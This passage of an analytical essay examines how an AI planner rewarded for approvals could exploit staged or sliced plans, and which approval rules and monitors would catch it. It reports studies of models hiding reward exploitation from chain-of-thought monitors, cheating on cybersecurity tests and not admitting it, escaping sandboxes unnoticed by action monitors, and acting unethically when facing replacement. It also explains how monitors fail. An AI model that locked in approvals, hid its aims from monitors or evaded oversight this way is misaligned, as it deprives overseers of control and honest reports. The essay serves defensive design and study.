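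The timing test uses the point at which a bad plan becomes worth finishing. For the plan that costs 150 and is worth 100, that point comes after spending 50. If the same plan is worth 120, it comes after spending 30. The finished plan's value doesn't affect what the work reveals or when. So if reports of overruns tend to arrive just after 50 in the first case and just after 30 in the second, the planner, not the work, probably determines their timing.

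### Clustering below a threshold

Governments have long looked for split purchases, and economists have a simple method for finding signs of them. Contracts worth more than a set limit usually have to go through open competition. If the limit didn't influence contract values, the number of contracts should change smoothly with their value. A cluster of contracts just below the limit, with a gap just above it, suggests that somebody is adjusting the values.

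Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below new value limits. Contracts for construction and services then bunched just below those limits, as did contracts for goods to a lesser degree. Because the limits were new, the bunching is hard to explain by natural prices. The manipulated contracts were also about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which makes an innocent explanation less plausible.

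The same check works on a planner's requests. Suppose the firm reviews any request that costs 10 or more, and the planner submits 50 requests costing between 8 and 9, 180 between 9 and 10, and 12 between 10 and 11. The planner is evidently responding to the limit. If the firm lowers the limit to 7 and requests then cluster just below 7, the firm can rule out that many jobs just happen to cost a little over 9.

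A pile of requests just under the approval limit doesn't show that the planner split anything. It may have trimmed one job from 10.4 to 9.9, which does the firm little harm. To tell trimming from splitting, a reviewer has to add up the requests that belong to the same project, which could be difficult if the planner labels its own requests.

Avoiding review isn't always harmful, either. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2019) found substantial bunching in American federal contracts, but also that contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards. According to VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, Italy's procurement rules are so strict that getting around them may improve purchases as well as invite abuse. A planner that keeps its requests below 10 may likewise be avoiding unnecessary review. To find out, the firm would have to send a random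 sample of the small requests for full review and see whether the reviewers would have refused many of them.

### Would this step be worth having on its own?

Environmental regulators have a more direct test for divided projects. American courts have often asked whether each part has "independent utility", meaning roughly that it would be worth building even if the other parts never followed. A road that ends in a field has little use on its own, so someone is probably planning to extend it.

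This test now has weaker legal support. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, rescinded its government-wide rules under the National Environmental Policy Act. That leaves the statute, the Supreme Court's reading of it and each agency's own procedures (*NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, 2026). The Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* by eight votes to none in May 2025. Under that ruling, agencies need not analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and courts owe the agencies substantial deference (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025).

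The question can still arise after the ruling. The Court accepted that some cases would be close, such as when houses are built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort, and a legal commentary published by JD Supra warns developers to expect further challenges over divided projects. Those challenges now look harder to win, though. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, puts the agencies' success rate at 92% in the 13 cases published after the ruling in 2025, but that figure isn't specific to disputes over splitting.

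European law is formally stricter. *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) examines salami slicing before and during environmental assessments. The EU's Court of Justice has held that developers can't escape an assessment by splitting a project, and it looks at the combined effects of the parts.

British courts inherited the European rule but seldom find a violation. LexisNexis' *EIA project definition* (2019) describes a 2019 case in which the court treated two neighboring schemes as separate projects because each could stand alone. Collar and Sismey-Durrant, in *Environmental impact assessment recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment*, call the "bridge to nowhere" a rare case in which a court agreed that salami-slicing had happened. The bridge had no use without the housing development meant to follow it.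 They also note that two sets of works can have cumulative effects without being one project.

Independent utility works well as a test for staged proposals if information counts as a use. The pilot on a few hundred database records passes because the firm learns something worth the price even if it goes no further, but the full conversion fails because it leaves the firm with records that its billing software can't read. The newer American approach works poorly here because a planner's stages are always separate in time, and a firm that ignored later stages for that reason would miss the pattern it was looking for.

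The test can fail honest steps and pass steps that add up to a bad plan. Laying the foundations of a house fails, even in an honest plan, because foundations are no use without the house. Twelve small purchases can all pass because each is useful, even if together they cost more than they are worth. Failing the test shows that a step depends on later approvals, but to learn whether the planner tends to create such dependence, the firm would have to compare the step with other ways of starting the same project.

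### What the planner's reasoning can show

All of these tests infer the planner's habits from its proposals. It might be easier to read its chain of thought, the text that many AI models write while working toward an answer. If the planner has written that a full conversion will make the manager's next refusal too expensive, few innocent explanations remain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions.

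The method is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a system, and finds that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. In the technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties have weakened faster than they expected.

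凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. The choice between the reversible pilot and the hard-to-undo opening in the earlier example takes two multiplications and two additions, so a planner that capable could make it without writing anything down.

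Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show whether models do it without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks at where these abilities come from. Models that predict text better or have certain designs can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it does write. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

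A model with more control over its reasoning isn't always harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between the two depended on the task. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in the OpenAI study, too, models with more control weren't always better at getting past a monitor.

A planner trained on approval could learn exploitation that a monitor reading its reasoning would miss, even without being skilled or hiding anything. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on the same tasks. They rewarded one model in each pair for following the instructions and the other for something different, such as writing more than the stated word limit. The models with the wrong reward learned to break their instructions in 87% of cases on average, and a monitor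 that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these.

The reasoning mostly kept discussing the task as the instructions described it. Some models planned how to stay within the word limit, then wrote up to three times as much. Nobody had rewarded or punished the models for what their reasoning contained. Something similar happened in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment. In one version, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality because of a sign error, but it still hinted at nationality without stating it.

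By analogy, a planner told to find the best project but rewarded for approvals might write pages of sincere-looking analysis about the best project and still propose first the step that is hardest to undo. This is an inference from single-step tasks, but it is the most worrying result here for anyone who hopes to detect staging by reading the planner's analysis.

It also shows that clean reasoning is only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its planner has learned to exploit staging. If a monitor would flag 18% of exploitative proposals and no honest ones, finding one proposal clean lowers that chance only to 17%. Checking more proposals would help if each check were an independent chance to catch the planner, but the checks probably aren't independent. On one of Yan and Hewitt's tasks, the monitor's score for detecting the behavior was between 0.01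 and 0.04 out of 1, so reading the hundredth example would hardly have helped more than reading the first.

Seeing a model's reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference. A plausible justification for each step could well have this effect, and staged proposals usually include such justifications.

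Asking the planner directly is not a reliable way to tell. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and every model cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when the testers asked about the cheating, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

Training the planner to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning would probably make exploitation harder to detect. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzed a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

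Watching actions alone also has limits. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Staging needs no complicated actions, since each step is an ordinary proposal with a budget, so a monitor that looks for strange behavior would find little.

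Yan and Hewitt's remedy suggests a more promising use of AI monitors. They showed a language model a range of training outputs and their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward favored. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model earn reward. Then they added it to the instructions during training, which taught the model being trained to mention the real reward in its reasoning. Monitoring improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

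A developer could use the first part of this method without retraining anything. The developer would give a language model thousands of a planner's proposals, with their approval records, and prompt it for strategies that win approval. If one was "open with a step that is hard to reverse", the developer could give that advice to an untrained planner and see whether its approvals rose. If they did, the approval process would be rewarding lock-in, whether or not the original planner had learned to create it yet.

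## Which approval rules make staging unprofitable?

If the firm runs that last test and finds that hard-to-undo openings win more approvals, it has reason to change how it approves plans, even if its planner hasn't yet learned to exploit this. The table lists seven possible rules and how each affects the three routes to finishing a bad plan.

| Rule | Rational continuation | Weight on sunk cost | Slicing | Main cost |
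|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole plan with a total budget | Blocks it if someone can know the true cost at the start | The same | Blocks it | Less learning along the way |
| Fix a stopping rule in advance | Blocks it only if the evaluator obeys at a loss | Helps if someone else sets the rule | No effect unless the rule counts the total | Ends some good projects |
| Bring in a fresh evaluator | No effect | Helps partly | No effect | Loses context |
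| Limit the exit cost at each stage | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss if someone keeps a running total | Rules out work that has to start big |
| Forecast from similar past projects | Corrects the odds but can't pick out the bad plan | The same | No effect | Penalizes accurate estimates |
| Review small steps cumulatively | No effect | No effect | Caps the loss | More reviews |
| Invite competing proposals at every stage | Helps if a rival exposes the cost early | Helps a little | No effect | Duplicated work and lower first bids |

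Most of these entries follow from arithmetic. For stopping rules and fresh evaluators, there are also experiments with managers.

### Approving a plan together with its exits

An evaluator who sees at the start that a plan costs 150 and is worth 100 will refuse it. But often nobody knows the cost yet, and a single decision on the whole plan can remove the chance to learn it first. Suppose a test well costs 10, pumps cost 50, and a farmer has an even chance of finding water worth 100. If he must commit to the well and the pumps together, he pays 60 for an expected 50 and should refuse. If he can drill first and buy the pumps only if he finds water, he expects to gain 15.

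The evaluator can keep that gain by approving the whole plan with its stopping points. The farmer would approve spending 10 on drilling, buying pumps only if there is water, and spending no more than 60 in total. A request that exceeds the budget would send the whole plan back for review, not just the next step.

There is some evidence that people judge later stages of a project better when the first stage is presented as a real option, a payment that buys the right to continue without any duty to do so. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017), people who saw the first stage this way later treated bad news about the project as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less. In this setting, keeping the same decision maker was even better than bringing in a new one.

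A planner could misuse the same idea by arguing that the next payment "keeps our options open". Sometimes that would be true. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) examine whether managers who keep funding troubled software projects are responding rationally to options in those projects. A planner that makes this argument should have to name the option, its price and the date by which the evaluator will know whether to use it.

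### Who sets the stopping rule?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. The three that worked best were making bad outcomes less threatening to the decision maker, setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, and judging people on how they decided instead of on how things turned out.

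FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the third finding, a 2021 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, and records it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original materials as closely as possible and didn't reproduce the effect. The study tested accountability, so it doesn't show whether minimum targets work.

In a later experiment relevant to targets, reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives faced with a failing product launch. Better information about uncertainties and alternatives had little effect, apparently because managers distorted it to make the launch look more successful. Stopping rules that the managers wrote for themselves at launch also had little effect, which Boulding, Morgan and Staelin note conflicts with Simonson and Staw's result.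 The most effective aid was a new decision maker, followed closely by a stopping rule that the managers hadn't written.

The bias was large. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the managers in that study kept the product, depending on the condition, while all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information would have dropped it. In the control condition, 14 of 41 managers kept it, and none of the five aids lowered the rate that far. Some managers ignored the stopping rule they had written.

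A firm can have software enforce a rule so that no one can quietly ignore it, but this makes it more important to choose a good rule. In the earlier example, each of the 50 railways had an estimate of 80, a true cost of 100 and a value of 110. A rule that stopped any project more than 20% over its estimate would cancel all 50 just after spending on each passed 96, when about another 4 would have finished each one at a profit. A better rule would compare the remaining cost with the remaining benefit, though the evaluator would then need estimates of both from someone other than the planner.

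Wrongly ending a good project may also affect later decisions. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having made this mistake influenced escalation differently from having failed to stop a bad project.

### Stopping at a loss

An evaluator who compares remaining cost with remaining benefit will still continue when continuing is rational. In the running example, an evaluator with a strict budget would have to stop and lose 60, although finishing would lose only 50. If 10% of plans are like this one and the planner behaves as before, following the budget lowers the evaluator's average gain per plan from 4 to 3.

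She might still want the strict budget, because it could change what the planner tells her. She would gain 9 if the planner disclosed every bad plan at the start, and 0.6 less for each tenth of the bad plans it didn't disclose. The strict budget therefore leaves her better off if the planner discloses more than one bad plan in six.

A planner that earns a point per approval has no reason to disclose a plan's full cost. If it hides the cost, it wins one approval before the budget stops the plan, whereas it would win none by disclosing the cost. Besides setting a budget, the developer would have to change the score, for example by giving no credit until a plan finishes within its budget and deducting something for each plan that the budget stops. Hiding the cost would then earn less than disclosing it. The planner might respond by padding every estimate, which would make it lose approval for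 some good plans, so the developer would need to test the size of the deduction. The new scoring rule would also have to apply during training, since a rule added later can't shape what the planner learned.

### What a fresh evaluator can and can't fix

The best-known evidence outside the laboratory for changing the decision maker is *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both the money banks set aside for loan losses and the bad loans they wrote off. Loan losses didn't predict turnover, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that bad loans lead banks to fire their executives.

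That pattern may arise because newcomers can admit losses on loans they didn't make. A new executive may also write off loans early so that the losses count against a predecessor, or she may be cautious because she knows less. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* studied Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so the state of the loans can't explain when they left. Their successors set aside more for losses and cut lending, and the study emphasizes how little an incoming executive knows about a bank's risks.

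Other tests have had mixed results. In commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. They also studied bankers' refusal to acknowledge that a borrower was deteriorating. This suggests that a rule replacing the evaluator after a reported overrun would give the first evaluator a reason not to report it. The 2022 replication of Staw's experiment that FORRT records as mixed directly tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

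*Stuck in the Past* suggests why giving the decision to a new person may not be enough to stop a failing project. Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave business students and midlevel managers a case about a truck valve that needed $2.5 million of new machinery. Some made the launch decision, and their careers depended on it. Others only gave their boss an anonymous opinion of the product's prospects, then imagined spending two years on another project. Both groups then learned that the valve had an uncorrectable production fault and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing. Of 130 people, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

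People's initial beliefs about the product distorted how they read the bad news, whichever group they were in. Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that those beliefs drove the escalation and that involvement in the first decision wasn't necessary for it. The role of beliefs seems well supported, but involvement may well matter too. Its estimated effect barely changed after adjusting for people's updated beliefs, from multiplying the odds of continuing by about 2.3 to multiplying them by about 2.2. The effect stopped being statistically significant mainly because the estimate became less precise.

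A new evaluator who took no part in the earlier approvals may still pick up the optimism that causes the problem if she reads the planner's hopeful first proposal. The firm could instead give her the monitors' estimates of the remaining cost, the remaining benefit and the cost of stopping. This seems at least as important for AI evaluators, since the models in Xiao and Yu's search experiment followed a dead end just as often when the notes described it as somebody else's work.

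Replacing the evaluator doesn't help when continuing is already rational, because even an unbiased new evaluator with perfect notes would approve. It saves money only on plans such as the one that costs 170, which a biased evaluator would finish. If one plan in ten is like that, the saving averages 1 per plan. A review costs 2, so using a new evaluator for every plan would cost more than it saves. Calling one in only after an overrun would cost 0.2 per plan.

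Bringing in a new evaluator also loses knowledge. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) found that high staff turnover impaired the information banks produced and increased their risk, especially when experienced loan officers left. A newcomer who sees only three figures has even less context. One compromise is to let the original evaluator explain the project and have the newcomer decide.

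### Keeping exit cheap

To deal with rational continuation, the firm needs either early disclosure or a cheap exit. Suppose it keeps the exit cost, including any spending it can't recover, at or below 20 until an independent test has established the plan's true cost. If the test then shows that finishing would lose 50, the evaluator stops and loses at most 20. If finishing would lose only 15, she may finish and lose 15. So the limit caps her loss at 20 however much the planner concealed. With one bad plan in ten, it raises her average gain from 4 to 7 without any change in the planner's behavior. With a sunk cost weight of 0.3, she would still stop the bad plan, because after spending 20 she would pay at most 106 more, and 130 remains.

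Making a plan cheap to abandon also adds to its cost. The firm in the database example would have to keep its old records running alongside the new ones. If such precautions added more than 3 to the cost of an average plan, they would cost more than they saved. Some projects, such as a bridge, can't start small, so the firm has to rely on better information before the first stage.

The same limit can catch slicing if it applies to a project's running total. With a limit of 20 on unreviewed spending, two steps of 9 pass and the third triggers a review. If the whole plan costs 150, the evaluator sees that 132 is left to pay and stops, having lost 18. If it costs 108, she has 90 left to pay and finishes, losing 8 overall. The firm shouldn't let the planner decide which requests belong to one project. It could group them by the systems, suppliers or accounts they affect, though it would sometimes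 review unrelated steps together.

### Past projects and rival planners

An evaluator can also use reference class forecasting, predicting a new project's outcome from those of similar finished projects instead of relying on the planner's own figures. With the average cost overruns that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, an estimate of 90 becomes a forecast of about 130 for a railway and about 108 for a road.

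Such a forecast corrects the evaluator's wrong estimate of how many plans are bad. If she thought 10% were bad when 30% were, a record of 50 finished plans would have shown about 15 bad ones instead of the 5 she expected. She would then have refused every new plan, including the good ones, because she couldn't tell from the record which ones were bad.

Applying the same correction to every planner also favors those that leave things out. The firm can avoid this by basing each planner's correction on its own record. If a job costs 100 and one planner usually bids 80, the firm adds 25% to that planner's bid, but it leaves a bid of 100 unchanged if it comes from a planner whose past estimates were accurate. The record becomes much less useful when the developer retrains the model, because the new version may have different habits. A planner that learns about the correction could also start bidding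 70, which the added 25% would raise to only 87.5.

Rival proposals help most against a hold-up, but only if others can use the half-finished work. The firm should therefore require common formats and full documentation at the first stage. It should also ask for a costed proposal for stopping the project, because a planner rewarded for each approval would not offer one.

Competition helps less when the remaining work really costs 90, because a rival would have the same cost. Competition at the first stage also creates a winner's curse, in which the winning proposal tends to be one with an overly optimistic estimate.

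### Training on immediate approval alone

The rules so far change what the evaluator does. A developer can also change what the planner learns by rewarding each proposal only for the approval it immediately receives, as MONA does. The planner then gets no reward for shaping later approvals. It can still gain by slicing a plan into small steps or by making the current step look good, and it keeps any habits it copied from human projects.

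Training on immediate approval would probably limit the planner's performance, because it couldn't learn to look further ahead than its evaluator. Suppose a dull first step wins approval 70% of the time and leads to projects worth 40 on average, while an impressive one wins approval 80% of the time and leads to projects worth 25. Training on the value of whole projects would favor the dull step, with an expected value of 28 against 20. Training on immediate approval would favor the impressive one, unless the evaluator foresaw the difference and took it into account when approving steps. She could often do this for routine work, but the loss would be greatest in unfamiliar work, where a firm would most want a planner better than its managers.

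MONA also conflicts with a rule that withholds credit until a plan finishes within budget. That rule rewards early steps for later results, so the planner again has a reason to influence everything in between, including reports of overruns. A developer could use MONA where evaluators can judge a step well, and score whole projects only where independent monitors measure the costs.

### What current guidance recommends

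The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes a report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report states that people can't approve every action in a long task and recommends approval at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. It also recommends ways to undo an agent's work and describes a Google Cloud proposal to group actions so that people can reverse them together.

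These recommendations are consistent with the argument for cheap exits. But the full database conversion could pass a yes-or-no test of reversibility, because the firm can reverse it for $30,000. The request would have to state the cost of reversal. None of the four triggers detects a plan split into small steps unless the user sets a limit on the total.

The report also favors relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible if the planner is honest, but it gives an exploitative planner a reason to build a record on easy steps before it asks for a hard one. Bengio and colleagues support approval points mainly by showing that several companies and regulators have adopted similar ones, and they acknowledge that frequent requests tire reviewers. The report does not cover misaligned goals in "agents functioning exactly as engineered", so it would not cover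 a planner that learned staging from its reward.

Another approach is to tell the model not to stage its plans. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, Apple and Johns Hopkins, October 2026) describes a method in which a model writes and grades its own training exercises from a specification, a document stating how it should behave. One version of the specification, adapted from earlier work, tells the model not to split a prohibited action into smaller parts that each look compliant. It also tells the model to recheck its authority at each step, to prefer reversible approaches even when they are less efficient, and not to commit people to continuing costs unless they acknowledge the commitment.

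A costly plan isn't a prohibited action in the ordinary sense, but the same document also rules out anything the people in charge "would prohibit if asked", which includes a plan the evaluator would have refused as a whole. Together, the two rules would therefore cover staging by a planner that knows the true cost, but they would do little about one that has only learned that certain opening steps succeed.

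The experiments give only indirect support. When an email agent faced replacement, the method reduced its unethical actions from 79.1% of trials to 3.8%, but this was with a different specification, which explains values instead of listing rules. The version with the rule about splitting performed about as well overall, but Zhang and colleagues trained on the whole list and didn't test that rule separately. Their main safety benchmarks cover harmful requests, blackmail, power-seeking and flattery, not staged plans.

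A written rule can also conflict with the reward, as when a developer adds the rule but still rewards the planner for each approval. In conflicts of that kind, Yan and Hewitt's models usually followed the reward.
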